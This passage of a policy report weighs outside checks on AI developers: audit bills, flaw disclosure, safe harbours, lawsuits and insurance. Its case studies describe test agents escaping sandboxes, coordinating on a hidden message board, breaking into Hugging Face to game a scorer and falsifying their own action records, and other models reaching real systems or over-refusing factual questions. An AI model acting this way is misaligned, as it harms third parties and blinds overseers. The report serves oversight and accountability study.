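Fathom answers that the FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers and developers to the same public standard, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. SB 813 also bars payment that depends on the result. These protections would deter a verifier from openly selling certificates, but they would do less about its wish to be hired again the next year, which remains even when its fee is the same whatever it finds.

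Revoking licences also works best when failures are frequent. If restaurant inspectors overlook dirty kitchens, customers soon get sick. If a verifier overlooks a small chance of catastrophe, years may pass without one, and officials would have no failure to cite. Lesser incidents, such as the break-ins in 2026, would give them some evidence if developers reported them.

LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved a careless developer would have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason not to be lenient. One difficulty is that some insurers now exclude AI-related harm.

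The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of skills. But it cautions that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise, and that how people will use a model in different settings is hard to predict. A licensed verifier would face the same uncertainty as an unlicensed one, and its official status might make a weak conclusion look stronger.

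Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act leaves testing methods out of the statute, so competing verifiers can improve them as the science advances. This answers the concern that the law would preserve a bad test, but it does not help officials decide which of two competing tests is right. A developer could also choose the verifier whose test it expected to pass.

The ASSURE Act addresses the choice of verifier more directly than any of these rules, because evaluators assigned by the state do not need to please the developer to keep their role. The drawback is that the state must find good evaluators itself, and developers could no longer reward the best ones with more work. If a public fund or an industry levy also paid the evaluators' fees, the developer would have little financial influence over them. Otherwise, disputes over payment could still give it some influence.

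Congress may prevent California from trying this. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new auditing, risk disclosure and incident reporting duties on developers. It could therefore replace the Illinois audits and the ASSURE Act's evaluators with verifiers that developers normally choose. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027.

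## The case for outsiders who need no invitation: researchers, courts, insurers and defenders

Some outsiders can act without the developer's consent, which an embedded evaluator needs, and without a new law, which a compulsory audit needs. Researchers can test any product on sale, victims can sue under existing laws, insurers can refuse cover, and a hospital can fix its software before anyone attacks it. The case for relying on these groups is that safety should not depend on whom a developer chooses to admit, because the most careless developers have the least reason to admit anyone.

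### How a flaw gets reported and fixed

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system break a stated or implied rule about safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of the rules. For example, a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison exploits a flaw, and a poisoning that follows is an incident.

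A researcher who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, first repeats it to rule out a fluke and notes the model version. The researcher then reports it privately to the developer, whose staff reproduce the problem, decide how urgent it is, and retrain the model or add a filter. The researcher publishes after the fix or after a deadline, usually 90 days. The deadline gives the developer a reason to act quickly. Some developers run bug bounties to attract reports.

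This routine comes from software security and suits only some AI flaws. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator, counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, criminals could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Jailbreaks that work for almost any dangerous request qualify, and Transluce warns developers about such problems before publishing. It classes most other problems as behavioural flaws. The distinction makes sense because a flaw such as a tendency to flatter users has no quick patch, and keeping it secret would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

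Reporting an AI flaw is harder than it should be. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, but most asked for little more than the model's name. Developers said they also needed to know the version and the product through which the person had used it.

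The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The person who finds the flaw has to tell each company separately, or the others may remain exposed. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" its software equivalent.

FLARE-AI offers a remedy of the same name, a free form with six compulsory questions that can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a coordination centre labels each report so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to everything labelled "Llama 3.3". Researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether using it gets flaws fixed sooner.

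Easier reporting could also worsen the overload of reports that organisations have to read. The code-hosting company GitHub reorganised its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). A form that sends each report to dozens of organisations multiplies the reading. Well-equipped developers may also need bounties less now, because Anthropic's automated attacker matched hundreds of human participants on one set of filters.

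Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor accept reports about any company's systems. If three companies' agents escape from their test environments in similar ways, each company may treat its own case as a one-off, but someone reading the database can see the pattern. The databases include only failures that someone has noticed and reported, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

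### Why researchers want a safe harbour

A researcher testing a model's safeguards has to ask it for things the developer forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the terms of service of seven companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that they prohibited much of this work, even when the researcher meant well. A company could close the researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue. They also report suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem".

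Some researchers choose milder subjects than the ones that worry them most, or share their results only with close contacts, because losing their account would disrupt all their other work. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred, so it can't be used to estimate how many studies never took place.

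Researchers may also face lawsuits under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round certain technical protections. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy covers only criminal charges. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, says the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

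Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who follow the rules of responsible disclosure:

- Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue. It would treat the research as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it.
- Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would let someone independent review requests for access, and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

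With both promises, a researcher could send a model thousands of forbidden requests to measure how often its filter fails, publish an embarrassing result, and keep their account.

Criminals could pose as researchers, so the proposal bases protection on what people did. Anyone who steals data, disrupts a service or publishes a dangerous flaw too early loses the protection. Universities and nonprofits could also vet researchers and answer for any misuse of the access they grant. These safeguards work well for lawsuits, which come after the event. They are less convincing for accounts, because a developer that relaxes its biological weapons filter for vetted researchers has to worry about stolen passwords as well as false credentials.

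In 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved the sole right to decide what counted as good faith, so either company could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

Protection for outside researchers remains patchy. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the limits were unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. Johnson adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides when to call on them, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy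 supports a researcher's right to publish, but asks for notice first and permits only the minimum steps needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. Those terms suit reports of website vulnerabilities better than research that needs thousands of forbidden requests to measure a model's failure rate.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds no safe harbour for security researchers in bills from seven states, including those enacted in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place no duties on researchers, but Disclose.io infers that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request from someone testing a client's network with permission. It recommends Connecticut's wording, which counts access as a cyberattack only if it is unauthorised.

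Even a perfect safe harbour would cover only products that outsiders can use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies during the developers' own tests, which a safe harbour would not cover.

### Employees who report to outsiders

Whistleblowers can close part of that gap. An employee who has seen an unsafe internal test can tell a regulator where to look, or give a journalist documents that prove it happened. That employee may lose their job, valuable shares and the goodwill of other employers in a small industry, so few will come forward without protection.

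California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers some legal protection, and Anthropic publishes a policy against retaliation towards staff who report breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Legal protection is worth more, because a company can rewrite its own policy and is the party most likely to feel betrayed. The employees who told The New York Times about OpenAI's security did so anonymously, which suggests that they did not feel safe. But whistleblowers can report only what somebody inside has noticed, and for months nobody at Anthropic knew of the break-ins.

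### How the prospect of damages changes a developer's choices

Lawsuits can influence developers that ignore researchers. Suppose better monitoring of internal agents would cost a developer $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in at another company from 5% to 1%. The expected damage would fall by $4 million a year, from $5 million to $1 million, which is twice what the monitoring costs. The developer saves none of that $4 million if the victim bears the whole loss, but all of it if courts reliably make the developer pay. The developer then has a reason to find the cheapest safeguard that works, so the court does not need to know which one is best.

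The threat of damages works only if courts can reliably make developers pay for the harm they cause. Victims may never learn which model was involved in an attack, or may be unable to prove that its developer was careless. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion would be ruined by a $60 billion disaster or a $600 billion one, so the threat of damages is weakest for the catastrophes that worry people most.

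Three lawsuits filed in San Francisco in autumn 2026 test how far courts will go.

| Who sued | Date | Defendants | Main legal claim | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September | OpenAI | OpenAI broke California's computer crime law through its agents' attack on Hugging Face | An order to prevent a repeat |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Developing the most advanced AI is an unlawful business practice | A halt to new models |
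| The State of California | 16 November | OpenAI | OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing products without suitable safeguards | Safer practices and financial penalties |

LASST's case depends on whether a company is responsible for what its agents do unprompted. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, under which defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove its claim, and the computer crime law it relies on concerns people who "knowingly" gain access without permission. The outcome may therefore depend on what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, and the warnings that employees reportedly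 emailed to executives could become important evidence. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

A public nuisance is a harm to the community as a whole, such as a polluted river, so California does not have to show that OpenAI's agents attacked the state itself. In *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, Farrell (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. The state wants penalties linked to what OpenAI earned from the riskiest parts of its business. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for problems that other developers share. This reply has some merit, since Anthropic's models had broken into three companies, but it does not answer whether OpenAI took enough care.

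The nonprofits want a judge to act before a catastrophe happens. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they cite recent AI cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about their technology. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The nonprofits say that these dangers have forced them to divert money and staff from other work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices they allege are unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence. This looks like the hardest of the three cases to win, because one state judge would have to halt a large part of an industry, mostly because of harm that has not yet occurred.

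The simplest test of the theory would be a suit by Hugging Face to recover its losses from OpenAI, but none of these cases is one. The plaintiffs mainly want judges to order changes in how developers work. A judge who did so would be doing a regulator's job without the engineers a regulator can employ.

The cases could be useful even if the plaintiffs lose. In American civil suits, each side can usually demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, so the public might learn things that no voluntary report contained. But two of the three suits concern harm already done, and courts are slow enough that the developer may have replaced the models involved several times before a judgment.

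### What an insurer would need to know

A developer that fears a large court judgment may want insurance, and its insurer then has money at stake too. The insurer can charge less for good safeguards, refuse to pay unless the developer maintains certain ones, or exclude some dangers from coverage. An insurer might pay for a break-in by an internal agent only if the developer had kept its monitoring switched on.

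The price depends on a simple multiplication. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, the fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, is

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year.

If a better sandbox halves the chance of a loss, the fair premium falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the sandbox pays for itself if it costs less than the $2.5 million saved.

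Suppose nobody knows whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%. The fair premium could be anywhere from $500,000 to $50 million. An insurer that charges $5 million when the true chance is 10% will lose an average of $45 million a year. If it charges $50 million to avoid that loss, careful developers will go without cover, and its remaining customers will tend to be the dangerous ones. The insurer also cannot tell how much a better sandbox reduces the risk, so it has no basis for the discount that was supposed to improve safety.

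Insurers have dealt with new risks before by capping what they pay and adjusting their prices as claims come in. This could work for break-ins, which have started to happen, but it cannot work for a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred, because there are no claims to learn from. AI losses may also happen together. House fires mostly happen one at a time, but a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of its users in the same week.

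These difficulties help explain why some insurers exclude AI-related harm. If Freedman and Hadfield are right that insurers need trusted outside assessments before they can cover it, insurance cannot replace audits.

An insurer's AI exclusion can also leave the loss with someone who had no control over it. Anthropic's terms, for instance, disclaim any warranty that its products are accurate, reliable or secure, so a business whose insurer excludes AI may struggle to recover its losses from anyone. Large customers might respond by demanding proof of safety before they buy, but a small firm may not read its insurance policy or the developer's terms until something goes wrong.

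### Making attacks harder whatever the model

Researchers, courts and insurers try to change what developers do, while defenders work on what an attacker needs besides the model. Instructions for hacking a hospital do no damage until someone finds a weakness in the hospital's computers, and a recipe for a virus is harmless until someone can make the virus. Blocking one of these later steps works just as well if the model's developer has no safeguards, or if criminals have copied and altered the model.

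In software, this means repairing flaws before attackers use them, and AI now finds flaws so quickly that patching has become the bottleneck. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced it would cut the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change applies in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

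A shorter deadline helps users if maintainers can meet it, because someone else may find the same flaw independently. If they cannot, attackers will read about flaws that nobody has fixed. Much of the world's software depends on small teams of volunteers, who may need help writing patches more than they need further reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also lists a service that looks for flaws in open-source software at the maintainers' request.

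Potential victims can also watch for intruders. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity during the break-in, and it did not need OpenAI's permission to look for it.

Someone who wants to attack with a virus built from a published or AI-designed sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy DNA from specialist manufacturers. A manufacturer can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check that the customer is a genuine laboratory, and refuse or report a suspicious order. These checks work the same way whichever AI model helped the customer, or if none did. But the buyer can look for a manufacturer that does not screen, split the order among several manufacturers, or make the DNA on a benchtop machine. The list may also miss a new sequence that works like a known toxin without resembling it.

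Cloud companies can also limit criminal use of AI, since running a powerful model for a large criminal operation takes more computing power than most people own. They can verify customers' identities, look for signs of attacks and close accounts. Websites that host models can remove versions made for crime, while email providers and banks can block fraudulent messages and payments. But each company sees only its own part of an operation, and closer monitoring would intrude on the privacy of many innocent customers. Criminals can also steal accounts or buy their own hardware.

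Defenders can do little about some dangers, such as an AI system that sabotages research inside the company that built it. They also pay for risks that other people create. A hospital must pay for faster repairs, and a DNA manufacturer that screens carefully may lose orders to one that does not. Governments can remove that disadvantage by requiring every manufacturer to screen, and they could enforce this rule even if they failed to regulate AI developers.

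## Whether outsiders find what developers miss

The case for outside checking depends on outsiders finding dangers that a developer's own staff have missed. Several investigations from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of this. A finding is the strongest evidence of outsiders' value when the developer did not already know about it, so it matters who investigated, what they could see and what the company knew beforehand.

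### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran each agent in a sandbox to isolate it from the internet and other agents. The agents got out, began working together, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for other AI developers.

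OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began using an internal server as an improvised message board in May. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board again, but the staff on call advised that the tests could continue. A week later the server failed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

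Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack on its systems. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of a problem in its research systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised some of those details from its own investigation. OpenAI therefore identified its own models as the likely intruders nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

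This is a good example of an outsider finding what a developer missed, and Hugging Face did it without access to the models. OpenAI would probably have made the connection eventually, because its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July and the stored files pointed to Hugging Face. But the victim had stopped the attack by then.

OpenAI learned much from its investigation that Hugging Face could not have learned alone. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve an exercise looked for ways to cheat, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the others. OpenAI also searched its training records and found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. Some agents had completed training tasks by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and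 this became more common as training continued. An outsider would have needed OpenAI's records of millions of runs to discover this.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company was testing the monitoring on an attack it already understood. A faster alert also would not have solved OpenAI's problem in June, when staff received an alert, found the message board and let the tests continue.

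### Three investigators, six days

On 26 August, the day OpenAI's report came out, METR published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

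They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the attackers were trying to fool the program that scored the exercises and were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had already been using the board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing an exercise to run an experiment that might help the others.

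The investigators nearly had to publish without most of the evidence. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI. To estimate what was missing, they sampled 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, in which they identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

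The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. If they had stopped after the two days planned, they would have missed this, and their silence might have reassured readers.

The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied about its findings, but could not rule this out. METR did find that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, which may have made their behaviour look more innocent than it was.

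OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Much of what an outsider might want to know was therefore out of scope:

- the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how much damage the agents did to Hugging Face's security;
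- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were good enough.

Because of these limits, the investigation can't serve as a check on OpenAI's management. The June decision to let the tests continue is the most troubling part of the story, and the public knows about it from OpenAI's own report.

### Where the two reports agree and differ

| Question | OpenAI | Outside investigators |
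|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| When did agents set up the board they used for the attack? | 8 July | 8 July |
| How many exercises were impossible? | No model had solved 22% of them | 30–40%, according to the people who wrote the exercises |
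| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to the exercises | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though many also wanted solutions |
| Did agents falsify records of their actions? | They tried, but no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | Yes, in small ways, in about 7% of the transcripts |
| Whom did they want to deceive? | The automated scorer, with little sign of attempts to fool people | The automated scorer, in every case the investigators saw |
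| What did they do to Hugging Face? | Ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process users' data) and downloaded four private code repositories | Out of scope |

The two reports agree on the basic events, which is some evidence that OpenAI described them honestly. That evidence is limited because both reports rely on records that OpenAI collected, and OpenAI says the outside investigation informed its own analysis.

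The disagreement over motive could affect which remedies work. OpenAI could keep solutions out of the agents' reach, but that would help less if the agents were mainly trying to deceive the scorer than if they were mainly trying to get solutions. METR based its view partly on an AI classification of 100 agents' reasoning, which it did not have time to check carefully. About 60 of the agents seemed to focus mostly on the scorer and about 30 on solutions or other agents' work, so both explanations have some support.

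The difference over falsified records is more serious, because developers rely on such records to see what their agents are doing. The two reports may refer to different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the discrepancy. If METR is right about the logs that OpenAI's monitors use, this would be the most important thing the investigation found that OpenAI had missed.

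### An assessment of four developers

METR had already examined OpenAI's use of agents before the break-in, as part of a pilot assessment of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, also covers Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's written reasoning, along with confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

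METR assessed whether AI companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months as the agents improved.

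METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. AI companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. METR also drew on its March 2026 review inside Anthropic, which found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

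The companies already knew some of this, because they had reported several of the incidents to METR. METR mainly added an overall judgement based on confidential evidence from four competitors, who would be unlikely to show it to one another.

The events of July seem to have borne out the warning. OpenAI had started the ExploitGym agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, but hundreds of them pursued a project that nobody had authorised. The assessment did not find the fault that made this possible, and could hardly have done so, because it ended on 16 March and the earliest known trace of agents writing files to OpenAI's internal server dates from 20 April.

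Later outside work did not catch the problem either. METR lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June, the same day agents inside OpenAI gained administrator control of the server. An evaluation of one model's abilities does not show what a company's other agents are doing.

### Checking a developer's reasoning

METR's second exercise, from August to October 2026, covered only Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on it. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

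The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the test results, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. News summaries tended to leave out these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for instance, opens with the simple statement that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

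Anthropic had made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public in August with the private report that METR read. In public, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

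Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

METR showed that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than in private, but it did not uncover a fact the company lacked, since the crucial estimate was in Anthropic's own report. METR's review of the February Risk Report had a similar result. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic's staff could have noticed these problems too, but people are often poor judges of the weak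 points in their own arguments.

### Tests by public institutes and by a competitor

Government institutes have found flaws that a developer did not know about. CAISI, for example, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that were new to OpenAI. AISI had unusually good access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said it let the institute test unreleased versions of the safeguards, use models that did not refuse dangerous requests, and read its safety monitors' reasoning. The testers could therefore look for weaknesses in each layer of protection separately.

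Other outside tests mainly confirm or measure a danger. AISI measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which had already led Anthropic to hold the model back. In 2025 METR tested GPT-5 before its release and used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review revealed many cases of cheating, but also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI already knew about the general problem, having studied cheating by its models for years. The finding was still useful because a model that cheats on a test can appear more skilled than it is.

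Institutes that test several companies' models can also show that a fault occurs in more than one developer's models. METR points to an AISI report that other companies' agents improvised message boards during cyber tests, much as OpenAI's agents did.

Competitors can also act as outside testers. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made few mistakes but were less useful.

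It is hard to tell how much of this surprised either company. Anthropic reported that most of the models from both companies flattered users to some degree, but OpenAI already knew this and had withdrawn an especially flattering version of GPT-4o that April. Competitors bring skilled staff, and they run tests that the other company has not designed its model around. But this exchange covered only models already on sale, so it could not have exposed a fault in either company's internal systems.

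### What Anthropic found in its own records

The strongest example of a developer finding its own faults is Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that the search began two days later. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and announced on 30 July that its models had reached the real systems of three organisations.

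Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that worked on the tests. One model entered a production database, another published malicious software that 15 real computers downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm.

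Two of the three victims did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, whereas at Hugging Face the victim noticed first. Without Anthropic's search, those two organisations might never have found out, and no outside evaluator could have searched the same transcripts without Anthropic's permission. Using an outside specialist also does not guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake, since Irregular was involved in the misunderstanding.

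However, Anthropic had held the relevant transcripts for months and searched them only after a competitor's embarrassment. It found the break-ins within a week once it knew what to look for, which suggests that it could have found them much earlier. In September, after its July announcement, the company disclosed a fourth case in which a model had entered someone else's systems without authorisation (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

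### Which faults each side tends to find

Developers have been good at working out what happened and why, because they hold the records and know how they trained the model. They have been worse at recognising during an incident that something odd is dangerous. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not suspect that its supposedly isolated tests had reached real companies.

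Outsiders have done well when they had a different job from the developer's staff. Hugging Face was defending its own computers, CAISI was trying to break into a product, and METR was looking for gaps in Anthropic's written argument. None of them needed to understand the developer's systems better than its engineers did. Outsiders have a much weaker record of discovering an unsuspected fault inside a company while the fault is still developing. Most have had little chance to try, because they tested finished models, visited briefly or arrived after the damage was done.

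Counting each side's successes would not show which finds more. Developers fix many faults without announcing them, and may keep quiet about the most embarrassing ones. Outsiders have little reason to publicise a test that found nothing. The published cases also come mainly from companies that cooperate. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. In the four-company assessment, METR let participants withdraw without public notice, so the public cannot tell whether another company started and then dropped out.

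A fairer test would have a developer and an outside team examine the same system separately and record their findings before comparing them. The two reports on the Hugging Face break-in come closest, but OpenAI chose the period, supplied the evidence, and used the outsiders' work in its own analysis.

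## How much access outsiders can be given safely

The outside investigators at OpenAI found the falsified records only after they had a fuller set of transcripts, but thieves and competitors would also want such transcripts.

### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can give evaluators: access to the model, information about it, and time. The kinds of access and information below are listed roughly from shallowest to deepest.

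| What the outsider gets | Question it helps to answer | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How does the model behave for ordinary customers? | Nothing, because anyone can use it |
| A private connection to an unreleased model | Does the model show dangerous abilities before it goes on sale? | Strangers could use the model early |
| A version with safeguards removed | How much harm could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Criminals would have a model that rarely refuses |
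| The model's written reasoning | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Competitors could train their own models on it |
| Some internal data, and permission to fine-tune (train the model a little further) | What could the model do after small changes? | Clues to the model's size and design, and recipes for getting past its safeguards |
| Full internals, including the weights | What is going on inside the model when it answers? | A thief could copy the whole model and strip out its safeguards |
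| Training records and internal test results | What might the model have learned, and did the developer report its tests fairly? | Competitors could copy the developer's methods |
| Staff, documents and live systems | Do the safeguards work in practice? | Unwritten know-how, security weaknesses and evidence for lawsuits |

The first four rows cover black-box access, where outsiders can only send requests and see the answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal data, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access includes all of the model's internals.

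*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full argument that evaluators need more than the ability to send a model requests and read its answers. With only that access, an evaluator can try a tiny share of the possible requests, so finding no problems proves little. The evaluator also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. Researchers with access to a model's internals find stronger attacks, and they developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on models whose internals were open.

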